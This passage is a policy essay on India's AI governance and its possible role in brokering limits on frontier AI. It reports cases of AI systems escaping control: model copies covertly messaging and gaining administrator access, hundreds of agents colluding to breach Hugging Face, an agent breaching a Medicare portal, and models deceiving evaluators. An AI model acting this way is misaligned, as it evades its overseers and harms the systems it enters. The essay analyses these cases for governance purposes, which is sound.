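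Indian critics object to the principle for domestic reasons. A commentary in The Wire argues that it puts speed of deployment ahead of precaution and people's rights, and that the guidelines rely on voluntary measures even where the state uses AI in welfare and policing. The commentary describes the enforcement accurately. Krishnan stressed at the launch that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

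The committee advised regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" and similar burdens unless they judged them necessary. This advice reflected the events of March 2024, when the government told platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested AI models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws already covered many of the harms. For instance, impersonating someone with a deepfake can break both the Information Technology Act and the criminal code.

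### Loss of control in the guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* address frontier dangers more directly than the New Delhi Declaration that India proposed three months later. They list loss of control as one of six kinds of risk, alongside malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risk and threats to national security. They also warn that advanced systems might create covert ways of communicating with one another and cause a "disruptive loss of control". India's officials therefore knew the argument and had accepted a version of it at home, so its absence from the declaration was a diplomatic choice.

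The committee's remedies are mostly for organisations that use AI. It wants a person to review important decisions before they cause harm. The committee suggests circuit breakers for software that acts too fast for such review, as in automated share trading, to stop the system when something goes wrong. It also recommends regular testing and records that an auditor can check.

These rules are sensible for a bank or a power company. At a bank, for example, an employee can overrule a model that recommends refusing a loan. The rules do much less about a model that has learned during training to behave well only when someone is testing it. The bank cannot see how the developer trained the model, and its employee may have no reason to distrust a plausible answer. Somebody has to examine the model itself, but the committee says India will generally regulate applications, not the underlying technology.

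The committee also gives "systemic risk" a different meaning from the one in European law, where it refers to the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The committee means disruption to the supply of AI through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation, so an American decision to cut off a model would count. A negotiator who proposed a treaty on systemic risk would have to find out which meaning India had in mind.

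The committee notes at the start of the guidelines that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in scientific research and other fields within a decade, and asks what that would mean for governance. It does not really answer the question, but for the long term it recommends studying possible futures and passing new laws as risks and capabilities emerge.

It also proposed an AI Governance Group under the government's principal scientific adviser, with the IT, home and foreign ministries among its members. An expert committee would brief the group on new capabilities and on India's AI diplomacy. This could bring together the officials who understand the models and those who negotiate about them. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed both bodies as recommendations.

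### The ministry's reply

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also warned publicly that increasingly powerful models could have catastrophic consequences.

IT ministry sources replied on 21 September that India was not at the frontier and had no reason to pause its own research, according to Business Standard. They neither endorsed the slowdown nor called it containment, and they accepted part of the case for it by placing the problem in frontier models. A state acting as an amplifier would have had little reason to concede that, and could have used Kratsios's argument that safety rules keep developing countries out of the AI economy. The Trump administration was opposing a halt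 at the time, so Indian officials would have been siding with a powerful government.

The sources did not act as a bridge between governments either. The ministry could have said, without pausing any Indian project, that it hoped the leading companies would slow down, or that it would support a halt if Indian users kept access to existing models. Either answer would have given the other governments something to discuss. Reporters had asked only about India's own research, and the sources went no further, so their reply stayed out of the wider debate.

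Indian officials may have wanted to avoid taking sides. Xi was due in Washington later that week for talks with Trump. Supporting the companies' call for a slowdown would have put India at odds with the White House, and India needs American chips.

Their claim that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models also needs some qualification. In February the Press Information Bureau had described India's vision as building "the full AI stack", with its own models as well as applications. A country can build a full stack with models well behind the best, as Sarvam's are. But an official who expected India to reach the frontier one day would have more reason to oppose a cap than these sources admitted.

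### What counts as an incident

The sources were more definite about incident reporting. Reporters asked whether the government would tighten its rules after recent cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took actions nobody had requested. The sources replied that the existing duty to report cyber incidents already covered such cases. The ministry was tightening "the norms, timeframe and content of the reporting", according to Business Standard.

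That duty is strict on paper. Since 2022 CERT-In, the national agency for cyber emergencies, has required companies and public bodies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. The content of these reports probably matters more than the deadline, which is already short. A hospital can tell CERT-In that somebody copied its patient records, but it may not know that an AI agent did it, let alone which model the agent used or what its instructions were.

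A developer may know about a breach by its agent long before the victim does. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A six-hour reporting deadline for the victim is of little use if the victim hasn't noticed the breach. India would have to make clear that the deadline also binds a foreign developer whose agent enters an Indian system.

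The cyber rules also don't cover some early warnings. If a company found during a test that its model had deceived evaluators or tried to copy itself, but no outside system was harmed, India's cyber agency might have nothing to investigate. A government would want to hear about such near misses before the model went on sale.

The national database of AI incidents that the committee recommended could collect them. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* suggest that organisations report confidentially and without fear of penalties, and that regulators keep local databases which a central one can search. Companies are more willing to admit mistakes on these terms. But reporting would be voluntary, and the committee mainly wanted evidence of past harm in India. A foreign laboratory would have little reason to send the Indian government the results of an alarming internal test.

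### Does a country without frontier models have a stake?

The ministry's argument holds for India's own research. Stopping work on Sarvam's models would deprive Indian users of a service in their own languages and do almost nothing to reduce the danger from far larger models.

It is a much weaker reason to ignore what happens elsewhere. If India builds foreign models into its digital infrastructure, a serious fault that a developer missed could affect a pension office or a tax portal. Leaving such risks to other countries would also be hard to reconcile with the role India accepted in Seoul in managing them.

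Models that no Indian uses can also put an Indian bank at risk. Criminals in another country can use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in the bank's software, or an AI agent can enter the bank's systems during a badly designed test. Regulating Indian AI applications does not help with either risk.

Even an unreleased model can affect India. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack that one of its internal models had found on certain mathematical problems used in encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the current American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, but expected it to improve. India's payment and identity systems depend on encryption, so India could have to deal with a model's discoveries even if it refused to let the model into its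 market.

A slower frontier would give Indian organisations more time to prepare. Suppose a new American model becomes very good at finding software flaws, and a freely downloadable model matches it a year later. Indian hospitals and state governments then have a year to repair their systems before criminals can run such a model privately. If the frontier advances more slowly, they have longer between rounds of repairs. Rich companies can buy the best defensive tools as soon as they appear, so the extra time would help most in organisations with old software and few engineers, and India has a great many of these.

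India's stake does not oblige it to support a slowdown, however. Better models could also help Indian doctors and teachers, and a slowdown would delay those benefits. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might take the lead, which few people in New Delhi would welcome. Indian officials could weigh all this and decide that they preferred rapid progress. Others could then argue with their reasons, but the sources did not offer a position on the merits of a slowdown.

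The analysts quoted by CNA put adoption first. But the more widely Indians adopt foreign models, the more the safety of those models matters to India, because a frontier model's failure would do more harm in an application capital than in a country that barely used AI.

India might also stay quiet because it doubts that Washington and Beijing would listen. But the abandoned rule of March 2024 would have made foreign companies seek permission to serve a market they badly want. If the ministry could threaten to require permission over chatbots that embarrass the prime minister, it could also ask for evidence that a frontier model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

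### The delayed consultation paper

India's position on domestic regulation has changed faster than its position on limits abroad. In July 2026, eight months after the committee saw no need for a separate AI law, Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that Krishnan thought existing laws had coped with the first problems but India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved.

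Vaishnaw went further on 17 September, saying that every new technology needs regulation, mainly to protect users. He compared AI with nuclear technology to make a point about safety, not about unequal treatment, which had been Jaswant Singh's complaint in 1998. Business Standard quoted him as saying that nuclear technology is physical, so people find it easier to imagine how to make it safe. He called AI safety "a very complex thing" and said the government was working with industry on the right way to regulate it.

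On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as the basis for future rules. The New Indian Express reports that it was to cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and other matters, with safety as "the most important point". He meant safety in the use of AI. He also said that industry had to take "the primary responsibility" and that law alone could not regulate the technology. He wanted a "techno-legal" solution, in which engineers build legal requirements into the software. A labelling rule, for example, could require a program to mark every image it generates, so that other software can recognise the image as artificial.

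This approach suits harms that officials can define in advance. An Indian rule introduced in February 2026 requires platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it. Platforms can check their compliance by timing removals. Nobody yet knows how to write a similar rule that would reliably stop a highly capable model from deceiving its developer.

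On 29 September, Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted an Indian framework suited to the country's languages, scale and focus on applications, but disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough. Such a framework could protect Indians from deepfakes that an American pact did not cover, but if it covered only applications, it would leave oversight of the underlying frontier models to the United States.

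By 23 October Vaishnaw thought the risks of AI justified a law. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he told a conference in New Delhi that a public consultation on it would start in the coming weeks. On 6 November, two days before his deadline, technology shares fell around the world because investors expected tighter American regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Rediff reported that when Vaishnaw was asked whether this was an opportunity for India, he repeated that India aimed to become the application capital and called the AI industry "very tumultuous".

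The ministry missed the deadline for its paper on India's own rules. In September, ministry sources had distinguished frontier models from India's own work. But on 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption, the ministry was citing advances in such models as the reason it could not finish the paper.

The explanation could be an excuse for ordinary lateness. A one-month timetable was optimistic for such a broad subject, and Vaishnaw had announced it in a speech before the department had written anything. But if the ministry meant what it said, it may be reconsidering whether India can regulate applications without regulating the models, since rules on deepfakes and removal times would not have needed to wait for developments in frontier AI. In that case, the paper should propose duties for the companies that develop the models Indians use, such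 as testing them before release or reporting dangerous behaviour to CERT-In.

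## What a bridging role would require

Indian writers outside the government have outlined the bargain that the IT ministry did not offer in September 2026. The frontier companies would accept a limit, and in return other countries would get access to models, some computing power and a part in running the agreement. A broker has to find terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. India would also have to decide what it could contribute, since it has no frontier models to limit and few chips to share.

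### Two Indian proposals

Two days after the BRICS leaders adopted their declaration, MK wanted India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pause with a fixed review date, without waiting for another summit. Evaluators inside the companies would verify the pause, and agreed capability thresholds would trigger more testing or a halt. India would pair the pause with wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems, because a pause alone would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

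A pause that stopped every developer would keep Sarvam behind the leading companies, but one that stopped only the companies above a threshold would let it narrow the gap. Even then, the leaders could earn money from their existing models and buy chips for when the pause ended. If the pause lapsed automatically on the review date, companies would have a strong reason to stockpile. If it continued until every government agreed to end it, any one of them could block a restart. MK does not say which rule India should propose.

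The access that MK asks for would not cost the leaders much. India already pays for public computing and local-language models, and American companies are keen to sell it their services. But India has no guarantee that those services will continue. Washington could provide one without spending money, though it would give up some freedom of action.

In mid-2025, Waslekar, who heads the international think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed a more detailed agreement in *India's AI Gambit*. The agreement would cap training at 10²⁸ calculations for an initial ten years, with reviews every five years. The essay puts this cap at 100,000 times what Indian language models were using. It calls the idea an inverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the cap would bind the countries that are ahead and leave the others free to catch up.

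At first the cap would not have limited the leaders either. It is about 20 times the outside estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, roughly their historical rate, they would reach the cap in 2027. Sarvam's larger model has since reduced Waslekar's ratio from 100,000 to about 14,000, which still leaves India plenty of room. A cap this high is easy to accept, but a dangerous model could be trained with far less compute, because developers keep getting more ability out of each calculation.

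Waslekar also wants to limit running a model to 10²¹ calculations, but does not specify whether the limit covers one answer or a whole service. A limit on each answer would hardly matter, since a model using 100 billion parameters per token could write about five billion tokens before reaching it, but the same limit on a service with hundreds of millions of users would be drastic.

In return, governments would set up a neutral laboratory for research on science, health and climate, and regional training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. Waslekar models the laboratory on ITER, the international fusion project in France. Xavier notes that India is a founding member of ITER. India contributes about 9% of the project and has a right to all its results, which would be excellent terms for AI. But ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and the reactor is still not running, and an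 AI laboratory that slow would be sharing obsolete models.

Waslekar proposes that India assemble a core group of Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and then approach Washington and Beijing. Waslekar argues that both governments might be receptive because neither wants a few corporations to have too much control. The Trump administration's opposition to a halt in September 2026 counts against this.

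### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the United States and China are considering a three-year limit on frontier training, and an Indian official wants to know what the limit would be worth to India, in billions of dollars.

India would lose 1,000 in a severe AI failure, and the limit reduces the chance of one by one percentage point, so India gains 10 on average. The limit also delays the arrival of better foreign models in Indian companies, clinics and schools, a loss of 8. If it stops Indian developers too, India loses a chance to catch up, worth 6. Guaranteed access to foreign models and some computing power would add 5.

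| Invented design | Lower risk | Access granted | Slower imported models | Lost chance to catch up | Net result for India | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops training | +10 | 0 | −8 | −6 | −4 | 1.4 points |
| Only frontier developers stop | +10 | 0 | −8 | 0 | +2 | 0.8 points |
| Only frontier developers stop, and access is guaranteed | +10 | +5 | −8 | 0 | +7 | 0.3 points |

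India should reject a limit that stops all AI developers but accept one that applies only to frontier developers, even though the danger and the delay to imported models are the same under both. If governments enforced the frontier limit by rationing chips to India, India would again face the loss of 6 and should reject that limit too.

The last column matters most to a broker, because governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. An official who thought the limit would cut the risk by only half a percentage point would reject the first two designs and accept the third. Guaranteed access can therefore persuade governments that are only slightly worried about frontier AI to accept a limit.

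However, India would benefit from the lower risk even if it stayed out of the agreement. If Washington and Beijing limited their own companies, India would gain the 10 and lose the 8 without signing anything. By negotiating, it could win the 5 for access and avoid losing the 6. So India has a strong reason to take part, but the leaders have little reason to invite it unless it brings something they need.

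The value of catching up is the least certain number. The ministry sources who said India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models might put it close to zero. A defence planner who expected India to need such a model one day would put it far above 6. The planner would also count a loss under the frontier-only limit, because India could catch up to the cap but not pass it.

### What India could offer the leaders

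India could help most with enforcement. A company that secretly trained a model above the cap would want to sell it, and India could bar any model whose developer had kept inspectors out. Losing a market with more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users would hurt. Nachiappan's *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* advises India to bargain from "market scale, not rhetoric". However, the loss would be smaller in revenue than in users, because in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of its cheaper paid plan.

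Large data centres are another asset. A company facing a cap at home could try to train its next model abroad, so inspectors would need access to foreign sites, including the one Google is building in Visakhapatnam. If India opened such sites to inspectors, it would close a loophole that the United States and China could not close by themselves. It would also accept a duty that neither MK nor Waslekar asks of it.

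A contributor to a compendium published by the Carnegie Endowment thinks India should look for bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, build up industries such as processor packaging and testing, and use them as leverage in negotiations. This is sensible advice for the 2030s, but at present the leaders in AI could build their models without any Indian factory.

Indian engineers could eventually inspect the training systems of American and Chinese AI companies. Companies in each country would hardly welcome officials from the other, but might more easily accept someone from a third country. At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman suggested an international AI body similar to the IAEA. Such a body could employ these inspectors, but IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a blog post from an AI policy think tank, notes that it is unclear how it would work when the United States rejects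 global governance of AI.

India belongs to both BRICS and the American-led Pax Silica, so it can talk to both camps, but it keeps moving closer to the American one. In November 2026 it joined another American-led agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, which covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Even so, the Carnegie Endowment reports growing concern in the United States about India's dependence on Chinese technology.

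### Where India is weak

Verification is the most serious gap. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, call India's governance guidelines thoughtful but say the country still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted those guidelines, so this is close to an official admission.

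The incident they describe shows how demanding the work would be. During a training run at a leading laboratory, copies of an unreleased model found that they could leave one another notes on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the server crashed. In a later evaluation, about 700 of 1,200 agents, which had sent one another over 70,000 messages, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The laboratory needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

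An inspector who visited twice a year would have missed all of this. MK's embedded evaluators might catch it, but only if they could watch training as it happened and knew what to look for. India's safety institute, which assigns projects to universities and companies, has not trained people for such work. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), published 20 months after the government announced one, warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

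Reliance on American companies makes it hard for India to press Washington. In early June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic then cut off both models worldwide without warning, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). India could only ask for reassurance afterwards. Krishnan came away with an understanding that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

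This wording protects India from losing a model it already has, but not from a refusal to supply the next one. It also comes from an Indian official's account of a conversation. Still, it is a start on the access half of the exchange. A negotiator could try to turn it into a written rule that a government withdrawing a model for safety reasons must give notice and treat customers in all participating countries alike. Krishnan told Seth that the Americans were worried about how people might use the models and were considering an internal review before release. If India had qualified evaluators, it could ask for them to take part in such reviews.

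Rivalry with China also limits India's ability to act as a bridge. Beijing blocks India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it may not want to give India credit for an agreement on AI. Chinese commentators surveyed by IAPS saw little threat to China's position in the New Delhi summit, citing India's underdeveloped regulation, energy constraints and shortage of top AI talent. A broker does not need to be a technological equal, and China might find a weaker country less threatening in that role, but it would have to believe that India was not presenting American proposals as its own.

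India's easiest weakness to fix is its lack of a stated position on limits for frontier models. MK complains that the government has not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow down. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, had a good opportunity to state a position in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. He called for human oversight, said divisions should not let technology outrun diplomacy and described the Dialogue as a "deciding forum", although it cannot adopt binding rules. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), which reports his remarks, mentions no limit on frontier models.

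Singh also said that countries of the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance. This fits the exchange well if it means training evaluators so that poorer countries can help run an agreement, but negotiations might never begin if they must wait for the gaps to close.

### Washington and Beijing talk without India

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, so they do not need an intermediary to carry messages. Their first meeting, in Beijing, dealt mainly with trade. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* reports that Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several large Chinese companies, but that the leaders put off the harder questions of how companies build, test and export frontier AI.

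The United States and China went further in Washington in September. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, which is due to meet again in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each side, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but quotes analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

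Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. Washington had tightened controls on advanced chips for China just before the meeting. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

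The two strongest military powers have reached an understanding on military AI by themselves, while India has tried to keep autonomous weapons in a Geneva forum where it can block a treaty. For India, this is the beginning of the bargain between two powers that Xavier thinks it dreads. If they can agree on military AI without India, they can also agree on a cap on AI training without asking it.

The United States and China have not yet announced a cap, an inspection system or any terms for other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says in its full headline not to count them out either. ORF Middle East argues that Washington ties its willingness to engage on safety to keeping its technological lead. An American proposal made on this basis would look to China like containment, and might fare better if it came from a third country. That country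 would have to draft it well and persuade the Americans that it did not threaten their lead.

Incidents also affect countries outside the dialogue. The OpenAI agent that entered a Medicare portal caused damage in Australia, and another agent could do the same in India. India could ask to be warned through the new channel whenever an incident reaches Indian systems. This is a much smaller request than a seat in negotiations on a cap, and the warnings would give Indian officials some practice in handling such information.

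### How Australia helped to finish a treaty

Australia's part in the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because the two leading powers were talking directly then too. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Negotiators in Geneva, who had been working on a worldwide ban for more than a decade, still had to finish it after the bilateral deal.

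One obstacle to the treaty was the United States' demand to keep 2% of its chemical weapons stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined. Many developing countries thought this would create another treaty that let some states keep weapons forbidden to others. Washington dropped the demand in May 1991. Developing countries also objected to the Australia Group, the supplier regime that India later joined. They did not want to open their chemical plants to inspectors and still be unable to buy chemicals and equipment freely.

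Australia chaired that group, but it had also prepared for a treaty. It had held a practice inspection at one of its own chemical plants, and in 1989 it brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra. In March 1992 its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft of the convention, with compromises on the points still in dispute. The German chairman of the talks drew on it for the final text, which negotiators finished that September. In August, Australia had announced that the group's members would review their export controls, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the convention.

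Australia was a close ally of the United States when it acted as a broker, so India's membership of Pax Silica does not disqualify it from that role. The larger difference is that Australia had a full draft and people who understood inspections. Australia could also offer some of what other countries wanted in return, because it belonged to the group that controlled the exports. India cannot promise American chips or models, so Washington would have to agree to provide access before India could offer it to Indonesia or Kenya as part of an AI bargain.

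The promise about export controls also proved weak. The Australia Group kept its controls after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and developing countries complained about them for years. An Indian negotiator should therefore want the agreement itself to set out access to AI, with quantities and dates, rather than leave it to a separate statement of good intentions.

### What analysts think India is after

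Analysts disagree about whether India wants the bridging role. Waslekar thinks India is uniquely placed to bridge the AI powers and emerging economies, and MK thinks it could do so but should not claim "leadership it has not exercised". Xavier calls India the only rising democracy with both the interest and the capability to shape technology rules on a large scale. But Xavier sees no realistic prospect of binding global AI treaties and expects India to set up smaller clubs instead, like the International Solar Alliance, which it founded with France.

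The International Solar Alliance helps its members finance and build solar power but does not require them to burn less coal. A similar alliance for AI could train evaluators and share computing power. This would provide much of the access needed for a bargain that exchanges access for limits on AI, but it would not establish those limits.

Others see India mainly as a critic of concentrated power. According to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), India presents itself as a moral voice for smaller countries that may lack the resources to cope with AI. This view fits what Modi says at BRICS, but it does not explain why India did not mention concentrated power in the declaration it proposed in New Delhi.

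That omission is easier to understand if India was looking for investment. Nachiappan thinks India wants to bring developing countries together, attract money and shape norms "without committing to a binding global regime". In *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Mishra (2026) argues more harshly that the government seemed content with a seat at the table and money from companies it used to criticise. Mishra contrasts India with Brazil, which wants clearer legal obligations for the same companies.

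The view that India was seeking investment accounts for most of what it did in February 2026. Since September, that interest has become a weaker reason to expect India to oppose limits. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed a slowdown, so India could support one without offending the companies it is courting, though the Trump administration would be harder to satisfy.

*A US-India Partnership for the AI Age* (Bajraktari and Jaishankar, 2026) proposes a different role for India, which is to supply the talent and data that the United States needs to stay ahead of China. ISAS's *India and the United States* adds that no other partner can offer India as much computing power or scientific research. If Indian officials agree, they may decide that a close partnership with Washington is worth more than the uncertain rewards of mediating between it and Beijing.

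Other countries may also take on this role. IAPS points to Singapore, which is due to host an international meeting to update priorities for AI safety research, and Switzerland, the host of the next AI summit. Both have a reputation for building consensus and no border dispute with China. India could still work with them, for example by offering one of its data centres for a trial inspection before the governments meet in Geneva in 2027, much as Australia tested inspections on its own chemical industry.
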